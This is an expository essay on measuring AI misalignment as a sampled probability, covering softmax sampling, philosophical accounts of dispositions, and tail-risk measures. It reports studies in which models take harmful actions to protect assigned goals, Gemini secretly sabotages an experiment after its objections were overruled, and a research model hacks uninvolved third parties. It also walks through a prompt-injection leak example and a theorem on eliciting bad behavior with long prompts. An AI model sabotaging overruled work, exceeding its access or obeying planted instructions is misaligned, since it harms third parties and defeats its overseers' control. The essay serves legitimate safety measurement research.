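# Alignment as a Probability: Misbehavior Rates in AI Models That Sample Their Responses

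## How a language model's conduct becomes a matter of probability

A large language model is a computer program that continues whatever text it receives. Training on vast amounts of writing adjusts its internal numbers, called *weights*, so that the continuations make sense. The program writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in ordinary use it picks each token partly by chance, so the same model can give different answers to the same request.

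AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions and ethical constraints. Because a language model samples its responses, it may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and comply on the next try, though nothing about the model has changed. Such a model has a rate of misbehavior for each situation it might face, so there is no clear yes-or-no answer to whether it is aligned.

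### From scores to a choice of token

Every model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, it computes a score for each of them (machine-learning researchers call these scores *logits*). The scores can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Write $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $x$ for the text so far. Then

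$$P_T(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to one. $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. A low value favors the most likely tokens, and a high value spreads the probability more evenly. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) traces the use of temperature to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues.

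Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support program responding to a refund request. Its toy vocabulary has four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question and deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax at $T = 1$ turns into probabilities of about 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program is most likely to look up the order, but it denies roughly one request in fifty.

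The *sampler* picks the token. The simplest sampler chooses at random, in proportion to each token's probability. *Greedy decoding*, also called temperature zero, always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to exactly zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep.

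The weights and sampler together make up the *policy*, the rule that gives each possible response a probability in each context. Changing the sampler therefore changes the policy, even if the weights stay the same. The *context* is everything the model receives before it responds: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents, and any tool results.

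Computers draw pseudo-random numbers, so fixing the starting seed, weights, context and hardware conditions produces the same response every time. The probabilities describe what happens over many seeds. Even greedy decoding does not guarantee repeatable output from a commercial service. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the server processes many users' requests in one batch, and a change in the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Rounding then shifts the scores very slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response may differ.

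### A model that nearly always refuses

Once the sampler has picked a token, the program appends it to the text and scores the whole vocabulary again. The probability of a complete response is therefore the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on the tokens before it. For a response $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Suppose a model receives a request for help with a scam and, for simplicity, that its response has two steps with two options at each. The model opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.998 and with "Sure" with probability 0.002. After "Sorry", it refuses with probability 0.9995 and helps with probability 0.0005. After "Sure", it helps with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1.

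| Opening | Second step | Probability of the response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry (0.998) | refuses (0.9995) | 0.997501 | refusal |
| Sorry (0.998) | helps (0.0005) | 0.000499 | compliance |
| Sure (0.002) | helps (0.9) | 0.001800 | compliance |
| Sure (0.002) | backs out (0.1) | 0.000200 | refusal |

The two compliant paths have a combined probability of about 0.0023, so the model refuses 99.77% of the time when its responses are sampled. Under greedy decoding, the same model would refuse every time. In a thousand independent samples, we would expect two or three compliant responses, and the chance of at least one is $1 - (1 - 0.0023)^{1000}$, or about 90%.

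Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured a real case with the same shape. They gave the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 dilemmas in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing harm. The model first answered with a single token, for harm or for refusal, and then had to issue a command that carried out one or the other. Since the less likely token might hardly ever turn up, they inserted each token themselves and recorded what came next. The harmful action followed the harmful token about 98% of the time. It also followed the *refusing* token about 3% of the time. If $w$ is the probability of the harmful token, the overall rate of harmful action comes to roughly

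$$0.034 + 0.947\,w$$

The formula gives a rate of 3.4% even at $w = 0$. On this fit, when a model almost never chooses harm, most of the harm it does comes from refusals it fails to act on. The fit uses the same 3.4% for all 252 dilemmas, and Jaipersaud and Creager caution that the result may not extend to agents working in a less restricted format.

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling every possible response has some chance of appearing. But a particular response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one in a hundred, has a chance of $10^{-400}$ and will in practice never appear, and a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens rules out many responses altogether. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all the responses that would count as misbehavior, of which there may be astronomically many.

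In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) represent a model's possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. Each leaf is a complete response, and the misbehavior rate is the total probability of the harmful leaves. The sum has too many terms to compute in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ continuations just 20 tokens long, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. Nazeri and colleagues expect the rate for models with safety training to be "rarely exactly zero", though it may be tiny. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) starts from the similar premise that a model can refuse in the response someone happens to see and still give non-negligible probability to harmful ones.

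### Within-context rate and mean rate

Somebody or something has to decide what counts as misbehavior. The *judge* is the person, program or model that labels a response, and a *sample* is one response from the policy in a given context. The *within-context rate* is then

$$p(x) = P(\text{judge labels the response misbehavior} \mid \text{context } x)$$

In the scam example it is 0.0023. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same quantity under the name "query-risk". Averaging it over a distribution $D$ of contexts gives the *mean rate*:

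$$\bar{p}_D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

A mean rate is meaningful only for a stated $D$, which might be the prompts of a test set or a month of real traffic. The same policy can have very different mean rates on the two.

The judge's mistakes also affect any measured rate, and they matter most when misbehavior is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. About ten out of every eleven flags will then be false. Jaipersaud and Creager had a language model judge longer runs in a simulated mailbox, and one of them checked 30 of its labels and agreed with 25. The judge also had a third label for runs that never resolved the dilemma, ending in neither harm nor refusal. These made up 84% of the runs, while only 2.8% were harmful, so someone who saw only the 2.8% could easily have assumed that most runs ended in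 refusal.

For an *agent*, a sample is a whole run. An agent is a model run in a loop by a program that turns the model's output into an action, such as a search or a file edit, and adds the result to the context for the next output. A single unusual token early on can change the rest of the run. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran one fixed scenario 20 times on each of a dozen models. The agent works at a fictional AI project and has to run an experiment after its objections were overruled. A language model judged that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, interfered openly in 8, and did not interfere in 1. Another model conducted each simulation, so the spread of outcomes reflects that model's random draws as well as Gemini's.

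### Two sources of chance

The mean misbehavior rate combines two sources of uncertainty: which context will arise, and which response the sampler will draw in it. A model that misbehaves once per thousand responses in every context therefore has the same mean rate, 0.001, as a model that always misbehaves in one context per thousand and never in the others.

The algebra separates what the average blends. Let $J$ be 1 if the judge labels a response misbehavior and 0 otherwise, with the context drawn from $D$ and the response from the policy. Its variance splits into two parts:

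$$\mathrm{Var}(J) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x)(1 - p(x))\,] + \mathrm{Var}(p(x))$$

The first part comes from the draw of the response and the second from the draw of the context. The second part is zero for the model with the same small rate everywhere, and the first is zero for the model with one bad context per thousand, but the total is the same for both. A test that draws one response from each new context therefore cannot distinguish the two models by counting failures, however many contexts it covers. To tell them apart, a tester has to sample more than one response from the same context.

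Angell and colleagues criticize existing safety evaluations for concentrating on the range of inputs and taking only one or a few outputs for each. Nazeri and colleagues make much the same criticism of earlier work on rare harmful outputs.

One of the four security incidents that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, examined in 2026 shows how misleading a single sampled run can be. An internal research model was doing a hacking exercise that had access to the real internet because of a configuration error. The model broke into the systems of uninvolved third parties, then stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that same point, for up to ten actions at a time, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. The company doesn't know what would have followed. If each opportunity to stop were roughly independent of the last, the model would probably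 have stopped eventually, even if the chance each time was small. But if the decisions were correlated, it might have continued the attack indefinitely.

Those reruns kept the context fixed and sampled a new response each time, but Anthropic also varied the context. The model never backed off when a made-up company replaced the real one, and it backed off every time when its reasoning included a statement that the situation was real. *Propensity Inference* (2026) also found an effect of context across several test environments, where conflicts and threats in the situation made unsanctioned behavior more common.

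### The questions that follow

ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to a Chinese technology news item, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Angell and colleagues note that language models answer billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, a mean rate of one harmful response per million queries would still produce about a thousand harmful responses daily.

Four questions then need answers.

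1. **What has the propensity?** A *propensity* is a tendency that comes in degrees, expressed as the probability of an act in given circumstances. It could belong to the weights, to the weights together with a sampler, or to the character that a model takes on in a particular conversation.
2. **How should rates combine over contexts?** A low mean rate is compatible with a context in which the model always misbehaves. The alternatives look at the worst context, or at the rate that only a small share of contexts exceed.
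3. **What do a few bad samples mean?** Three bad responses in ten thousand may be random slips. They may also be the first sight of something that a feature of the context reliably sets off.
4. **How rare can anyone show a catastrophe to be?** Some acts would be intolerable even once, and a long run of clean samples is still compatible with a rate above zero.

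## Philosophical accounts of dispositions that show only sometimes

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a *disposition*, a tendency to act or react in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. They have argued for decades about how to describe something that reacts in a given way only some of the time, and about which part of a set-up has the tendency. Most of their examples are glasses, wires and dice, but both problems also arise for a model that samples its responses.

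### Why "would" is too strong

The simplest account, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is that an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this "simple conditional analysis".

The word "would" causes a problem for sampled responses. On the standard reading, "it would do M if C" is true only if the object does M in all the possible situations that contain C and otherwise most resemble the actual one. The model in the scam example refuses 99.77% of the time, so it refuses in some of these situations and helps with the scam in others. Both "it would refuse if asked" and "it would help if asked" are therefore false, and on this analysis the model has neither disposition.

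The same problem arises for ordinary objects such as plates. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, discusses John Hawthorne's point that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a dropped plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways. She argues that the plate is surely still fragile, whether or not it is true that it would break if dropped.

The analysis runs into difficulty even without chance. If the glass were wrapped in packing material, it would no longer break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the disposition. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reply that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not simply to break when struck. That reply is hard to reconcile with David Lewis's view that a disposition depends only on the object's own make-up. On that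 view, the packed glass must be fragile too, because an exact copy of it without packing is fragile.

A sampler raises the same dispute. Under greedy decoding, the scam model always refuses. We could say that greedy decoding masks the weights' tendency to comply, or that the weights and sampler together have no such tendency. Either way, if someone copies the weights and runs them at $T = 1$, the model complies at a rate of 0.0023. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can reasonably assess the weights and sampler together, but if anyone can download the weights, whoever runs them can replace the sampler. A misbehavior rate therefore describes the policy, which includes the sampler, and a claim about the weights alone has to cover every sampler someone might use with them.

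### A share of the cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), object that an if-sentence is either true or false, while one glass can be more fragile than another. They also imagine a sturdy concrete block that would break through a chain reaction if it landed on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. An if-sentence about that exact fall is true, but the block isn't fragile.

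They propose that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a *suitable proportion* of C-cases. A C-case is one specific way for C to come about, such as a drop from a particular height, onto a particular surface, at a particular angle. A more fragile object is then one that would break in a larger proportion of cases. The proportion need not be a majority. In their example, Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening even though he does so on only about a third of evenings.

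Critics ask how anyone could count the cases. A glass can fall in infinitely many ways, and most of the infinite sets involved are the same size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that cases seem to deserve different weights, for instance according to how close they are to actual circumstances. Counting is easier for a language model, which has a finite number of possible contexts because its vocabulary and maximum input length are finite. But nearly all of them are gibberish, so weighting them equally would tell us nothing useful. Someone has to choose the weights, which is the same as choosing the distribution $D$ used to calculate a mean rate.

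Vetter has a different complaint, that the account doesn't say what makes a proportion of cases suitable. A fragile glass might break in 70% of the cases where someone drops it, but in under 1% of all the situations it could be in, since in many of those it sits safely in a cupboard. If the suitable proportion can be anything from just above none to nearly all, the word "suitable" is uninformative until somebody says what determines it.

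She also gives a counterexample to the proposal as it stands, an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every possible fall. The proposal counts a case only if the object "would" break in it. Because this object might survive any fall, no case counts, and the proposal classifies the object as not fragile. Manley and Wasserman consider changing "would" to "would probably". Vetter points out that this requires two cut-offs, one for how probable the breaking must be within a case and one for the proportion of such cases. She prefers to define each case so finely that it includes its own outcome, which leaves only the proportion of cases to measure. She says that anyone who wants the more complicated version must justify it, which they could do by showing that it explains more.

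An account with two levels offers that gain for language models. A single count over finely defined cases amounts to a mean rate, which can be the same for a model that misbehaves at a small rate in every context and one that fails only in a rare bad context. The two-level account distinguishes them because it includes both the rate within each context and the spread of those rates across contexts. The model with one bad context is like the concrete block, and its weak corner is a *trigger*, a feature of the context that makes misbehavior likely or certain where it is otherwise rare or absent. Calling the block sturdy makes sense for a builder who drops blocks at random, but it gives no reassurance if someone is looking for the weak corner.

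### Popper's propensities

Karl Popper went further and treated probability itself as a disposition. He was arguing against the frequency theory, which equates the probability of an outcome with its share of a series of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that in the simplest version of this theory, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of 0 or 1, whatever its bias. With $n$ tosses, the probability can only be a multiple of $1/n$.

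In *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959), Popper imagined a long series of throws of a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with a few throws of a fair die mixed in. Each fair throw has a one-sixth probability of landing on six, even though the frequency of sixes in the series is one quarter. Popper concluded that a probability belongs to the conditions that generate an outcome. Similarly, if a different model wrote a dozen of the responses in a month of chat logs, the month's failure rate isn't the probability that any one of those twelve would be bad.

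On one account, conditions have a propensity of one sixth to produce an outcome if, were they repeated very often, the outcome would occur in about a sixth of the trials. *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability* objects that this explains probability in terms of probability. A fair die could in principle land on six every time, however long the series, so we can say only that the frequency will very *probably* come close to one sixth.

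Donald Gillies, in *Varieties of propensity* (2000), distinguishes long-run theories of this sort from single-case theories, on which a single trial has its own propensity even if nobody ever repeats it. He defends a long-run theory. Among the single-case theorists, David Miller and the later Popper hold that the propensity depends on the whole state of the world at that moment, while James Fetzer holds that it depends on all the causally relevant factors.

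Choosing the conditions is hard because one event fits many descriptions. A sixty-year-old patient who smokes and cycles has a different chance of surviving the year depending on which of these facts we hold fixed. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It is unusually easy to handle with a language model, because a tester can record the weights, the sampler settings and the exact context, and restore them as often as needed, as Anthropic did when it reran its hacking model from the moment it stopped. But the problem returns for broader questions. "How often does this model help with scams?" specifies no exact context, so the answer depends on whose requests we count.

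The single-case version becomes attractive again for AI agents, because the context of a long run, with its particular files and search results, may never occur twice. We still want to say that the run had some probability of going wrong, even if nobody saved the context and reran it.

### Humphreys' paradox

If propensities are probabilities, they should obey the rules of probability. Paul Humphreys argued in *Why Propensities Cannot be Probabilities* (1985) that they don't, because propensities run only from causes to effects, while conditional probabilities can be calculated in either direction.

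His own example involved photons, but an AI agent will serve. Suppose the agent reads a web page that has a probability of 0.1 of containing a planted instruction. If the instruction is there, the agent leaks a password half the time. If it isn't, the agent never does. The overall probability of a leak is 0.05, and Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{planted} \mid \text{leak}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.05} = 1$$

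Given a leak, the probability that the page contained a planted instruction is 1. That is correct as an inference from the leak, but it cannot be the page's propensity to contain an instruction. The page was written before the leak, so the leak could not change that propensity, which was 0.1 all along. If conditional probabilities were propensities, the same expression would have to equal both 1 and 0.1.

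Humphreys concluded that the standard theory of probability doesn't describe propensities. Hájek (2023) reports in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that Gillies thinks Humphreys's paradox doesn't force this conclusion. A long-run theorist can repeat the whole arrangement, page and agent together, many times. The backward probability is then the share of leaking runs that had a planted instruction, which is all of them, and nothing has to act backward in time. Mauricio Suárez replies in *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* that Gillies still identifies propensities with probabilities, which leaves him open to a variant of the paradox. A way out is to stop equating the two and treat a propensity as the property that produces and explains certain probabilities.

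Whichever reply is right, a policy supplies only forward probabilities, of a response given a context. Calculating a backward probability, of a context given a response, also requires the distribution of contexts. Suppose 80% of a model's harmful responses come from deliberate attacks. If the attackers lose interest, that figure will fall even though the model has not changed. The figure depends on both the model and its traffic, so it should not be reported as a trait of the model alone.

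### Does a seeded sampler have real chances?

A sampler's random numbers come from an algorithm, so under the same computing conditions the seed determines the response. A 0.23% chance of compliance may therefore be a measure of our ignorance rather than a real chance.

There is a serious case that the probability of a sampled response reflects our ignorance rather than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* discusses a principle that ties chance to possibility: if an outcome has some chance of happening now, it happens in some possible world with the same history up to now. Once the seed is set, only one response occurs in worlds with that history, at least under the same laws, so every other response has zero chance. The encyclopedia also discusses a similar view, which it describes as conventional, that classical physics posits no chances because it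 is deterministic.

Other philosophers are more permissive. Patrick Suppes, in *Some further remarks on propensity*, allows for propensities even in classical mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness* point out that a fundamental theory can omit chances and still be true of a world that has them, just as physics omits people. On this approach, chances can belong to a particular level of description. A model's responses have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 given its weights, sampler and context, but these become 0 or 1 once the seed is included.

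A tester mostly needs to know how the seed is chosen. If it is chosen by chance, for example from the exact moment at which a program starts, then the output is also a matter of chance, even though the algorithm itself adds no randomness. The model has a 0.23% chance of complying before the system picks a seed, and once the seed is picked, whether it complies or refuses is already determined. The rate is a good guide as long as the seed is unrelated to the request, even if the seed does not come from quantum noise.

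When that condition fails, the rate no longer predicts how often the model will misbehave. A tester who runs the same seed a thousand times gets the same response each time, and so learns about only one draw. Someone who knows which seeds lead the model to comply can pick one and get compliance every time.

### Human traits as distributions

Psychologists faced a version of this problem with people, since the same person can be talkative at lunch and silent in a meeting. William Fleeson, in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), proposed that a trait is a distribution of behavior. In three studies, participants repeatedly reported how they were behaving at that moment, over two to three weeks. The typical person showed nearly every level of every trait measured, yet each person's average was almost perfectly stable. People also differed reliably in how much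 they varied. On this view, an introvert is someone who is usually quiet but sometimes very talkative.

That is close to a description of a policy, but the comparison has limits. Nobody can put a person back into the same moment a hundred times, so Fleeson could not separate variation caused by the situation from variation that would remain in an identical one. A tester can separate them in a model by giving it the same input repeatedly. Also, a few weeks of reports about everyday conduct describe the middle of a distribution well but reveal very little about acts a person might commit once in a lifetime.

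AI researchers have borrowed this philosophical vocabulary. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), Ward and colleagues defined traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy as consistent patterns in a model's behavior. They found that some traits stay steady through a conversation in certain contexts, while in others the model mirrors its earlier behavior. We can explain this mirroring without attributing a separate propensity to the character the model takes on. Earlier responses are part of the context, so the misbehavior rate within that context can be much higher once the model has misbehaved, even though its policy is unchanged.

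### The ideal band

Using a failure rate to measure a tendency assumes that less of it is always better, which is wrong for many tendencies. For example, a model that is too willing to help will assist a scammer, and one that is too wary will refuse a chemistry student.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build this into their measure. They define propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviors, and they criticize the usual summary rates for depending on the mix of situations in a test. Their starting point is item response theory, the statistics of exam questions, in which the probability of a right answer rises steadily with ability. For a propensity they use a curve shaped like a hill. Each question has an *ideal band* from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and a model does well if its level of the propensity, $\theta$, lies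 inside it:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \theta) = \frac{\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\;\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(ar)^2}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Here $r$ is half the width of the band, and $a$ controls how steeply success falls off at the edges. The denominator makes the curve's peak equal to 1.

One of their questions offers a certain \$10, a 50% chance of \$30 or a 1% chance of \$500. The expected values are \$10, \$15 and \$5, so a model that is too risk-seeking wrongly picks the 1% chance, and one that is too risk-averse wrongly picks the certain \$10. On their scale of risk aversion, the band runs from −3 to 1. With $a$ at about 1.65, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at 0 succeeds about 90% of the time, one at 1 about 54%, and one at 3 about 4%.

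To find the bands, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate each question against a written rubric. They then chose the $\theta$ that made a model's record of successes and failures most probable. They pushed six families of models toward one extreme or the other, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted behavior better than either alone.

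That is good evidence that a propensity can be more than a summary of one test, but it is weaker evidence about danger, because the four tendencies measured were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. The hill-shaped curve also reaches exactly 1, which implies that a model at the middle of every band would never fail. The formula therefore cannot represent a model with an excellent temperament that does something terrible once in a million runs. Some tendencies also have no lower limit. A model cannot have too little inclination to blackmail people, for example, so the curve for that tendency has no lower edge and becomes an ordinary one-sided curve.

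### Three readings of "aligned"

Linguistic work on "fragile" helps clarify what "aligned" means. *Proportional dispositional predicates* (Gasparri, 2021) distinguishes "fragile" from "breakable", though the two seem to mean nearly the same thing. A block is *breakable* if it breaks in at least one relevant possibility, but *fragile* only if it breaks in enough of them. A sturdy block can therefore be breakable without being fragile.

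People who call a model aligned may mean something like "not fragile", in the sense that its misbehavior rate is below a threshold. Whether a model is aligned then has a yes-or-no answer, but only after someone has chosen which rate to measure and how low it must be. Vetter's question "suitable for what?" applies here, because the same rate could be acceptable for rude replies and intolerable for sabotage. Safety standards therefore have to set the thresholds.

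Others use "aligned" as a comparative term. They say one model is more aligned than another, as one glass is more fragile than another, without setting a threshold for counting as aligned. This helps a developer compare two versions of a model, but not decide whether either is fit to release. Even the ranking may be unclear, since one version can have a lower mean rate of misbehavior while the other is less dangerous in its worst context.

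On the strictest reading, a model that commits certain acts is not aligned, however rarely it commits them, just as a glass that breaks once was never unbreakable. We judge people this way when the act is grave enough. We would not call a host mostly harmless if he poisoned one dinner guest in ten thousand.

Taken literally, though, the strict reading rules out every model under plain sampling, which gives every response some chance. Cutting off unlikely tokens doesn't help, since a harmful response can consist entirely of likely ones. It is more promising to define the forbidden act more narrowly. Gasparri discusses a similar move by Aimar, who takes "fragile" to mean that a thing can break *easily*. Gasparri finds apparent counterexamples and keeps the proportions as well. For a model, the forbidden act might be carrying out a harmful plan over many steps, which a single stray token cannot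 complete. Even that has some tiny probability, so in practice "never" has to mean a very low limit on the rate. As on the strict reading, good conduct elsewhere still cannot make up for exceeding that limit.

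## Averages, worst cases and tail quantiles as measures of misbehavior

A policy has a within-context rate for every context it might be given. Comparing two policies, or setting a limit for one, requires reducing these rates to a single number, and the choice of summary can change which policy ranks better.

Of the two models compared earlier, one (Model A) misbehaves with probability 0.001 in every context, and the other (Model B) always misbehaves in one context per 1,000 and never in any other. A third, Model C, misbehaves with probability 0.1 in one context per 100 and never in any other. All three have a mean rate of 0.001, so by that measure they are equally well aligned.

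### Measures that look past the mean

Suppose we line up the contexts from the lowest rate to the highest, giving each one its weight in the distribution $D$. The *quantile* at level $\beta$ is the rate we reach after passing a share $\beta$ of the line:

$$Q(\beta) = \min\{\,t : P_{x \sim D}(p(x) \le t) \ge \beta\,\}$$

A *tail quantile* is a quantile near the top of a distribution, such as the 99.5th percentile of misbehavior rates, which at most 0.5% of contexts exceed. The model that looks worst depends on the percentile. At the 99.5th, Model C looks worst, with a rate of 0.1 compared with 0.001 for Model A and 0 for Model B. At the 99.95th, B looks worst, with a rate of 1, while A and C remain at 0.001 and 0.1. At the 90th, A looks worst because only A is above 0. A developer who picked the percentile after seeing the results could choose one that gives Model B a perfect score of 0.

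The *worst-context rate* is the maximum of $p(x)$ over a stated set of contexts. Over all contexts, it is 0.001 for Model A, 1 for Model B and 0.1 for Model C. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) takes the maximum over $n$ queries drawn from $D$, so the result depends on which queries are drawn. For Model B with 1,000 queries, the maximum is 1 in the 63% of draws that include a bad context and 0 in the rest.

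A quantile ignores everything beyond it. The 99.5th percentile of Model B would be 0 whether its bad contexts had a rate of 0.01 or 1. For this reason Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer a measure from finance called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which averages over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 Q(u)\,du$$

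At $\beta = 0.995$, CVaR is the average misbehavior rate over the worst 0.5% of contexts. Model B always misbehaves in one fifth of those contexts and never in the rest, so its CVaR is 0.2. The CVaR is 0.1 for Model C and 0.001 for Model A.

CVaR is also the highest mean rate a model could have after a change in traffic that made no context more than $1/(1-\beta)$ times as common. For the worst 1% of contexts, that factor is 100. If Model B's bad contexts became 100 times as common, they would make up a tenth of the traffic and the model's mean rate would rise to 0.1, which is its CVaR at that level. With $\beta = 0$, the traffic cannot change and CVaR is the ordinary mean. As $\beta$ approaches 1, CVaR approaches the worst-context rate.

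Jones and colleagues define two further measures. One is the share of contexts whose misbehavior rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$, written $P_{x \sim D}(p(x) > \tau)$. It leaves out contexts with lower rates, so it depends heavily on $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.01$, the share is 0 for Model A, 0.001 for Model B and 0.01 for Model C, but with $\tau = 0.0005$, Model A's share rises to 1.

The other is the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses. If the uses have rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the model draws each response independently, that chance is

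$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 90th percentile | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 99.95th percentile | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Worst context | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average over the worst 0.5% | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Share of contexts above 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
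| At least one failure, 1,000 fresh contexts | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| At least one failure, 1,000 tries in one random context | 0.632 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

### Who bears the risk, and whether anyone is searching

The mean rate is enough when harms simply add up. If each of the three models files a million invoices and each mistake costs \$50 to correct, corrections cost \$50,000 on average for every model, regardless of its tail.

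The tail matters more when the same people are repeatedly in it. Suppose a context corresponds to a user's language or medical condition, which stays the same from one request to the next. Model A then fails every user occasionally, while Model B fails one user in a thousand every time. The total number of failures is the same, but the average doesn't describe what happens to the users Model B always fails. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) argues for measuring more than the mean because a chatbot that does well on average may still serve its worst-off users badly. The share of contexts above a threshold is useful to an engineer repairing such a model, because it measures how widespread the problem is.

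When a single failure would be a disaster, the natural measure is the chance of at least one failure. If every use draws a fresh context from $D$, the mean rate determines this chance. All three models have a 0.001 chance of failing on each use, so each has a $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses. Concentrating failures in a few contexts lowers this chance only when contexts repeat. If all 1,000 uses happen in one randomly chosen context, Model B has a 0.001 chance of failing at least once, but in that case it fails on all 1,000 uses.

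All of this assumes that contexts turn up by chance, but an attacker can choose them. An attacker who tries random contexts, once each, still needs 1,000 attempts on average to get a first failure from any of the three models. The models differ when the attacker reuses the context that worked. Another failure then takes about 1,000 more attempts with Model A, ten with Model C and one with Model B. The attacker can also publish the context for others to use.

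There is therefore a strong case for using the worst-context rate when people search for contexts that cause misbehavior. The mean rate cannot exceed it under any distribution over the same set of contexts, including one that an attacker picks. Model A's mean rate stays at 0.001 whatever anyone does with the prompt, but this is not guaranteed for B or C.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model with any tendency to misbehave cannot have a low worst-context rate over all possible prompts. They state informally that if the model has a nonzero probability of behaving badly, some prompt makes it do so "with probability 1". Their formal theorem is narrower in ways that matter.

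They give every sentence a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and they write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

We can picture two writers. With probability $\alpha$ an ill-behaved writer, $P_-$, produces the entire text, and otherwise a well-behaved writer, $P_+$, does. A prompt is the start of the text, so it is evidence about which writer is at work. By Bayes' theorem, after a prompt $s$ the odds in favor of the ill-behaved writer are

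$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The attacker needs a prompt that the ill-behaved writer would be much more likely to produce. The theorem assumes that the two writers remain distinguishable, in the sense that each new sentence from the ill-behaved writer adds more than $\beta$, on average, to the logarithm of these odds. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the quantile level.) Some run of $n$ sentences must then multiply the odds by at least $e^{\beta n}$, so however small $\alpha$ is, a long enough prompt hands control to the ill-behaved writer. If that writer's average score is at most $\gamma$ after every possible prompt, where $\gamma$ is negative, then a prompt of

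$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences exists that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

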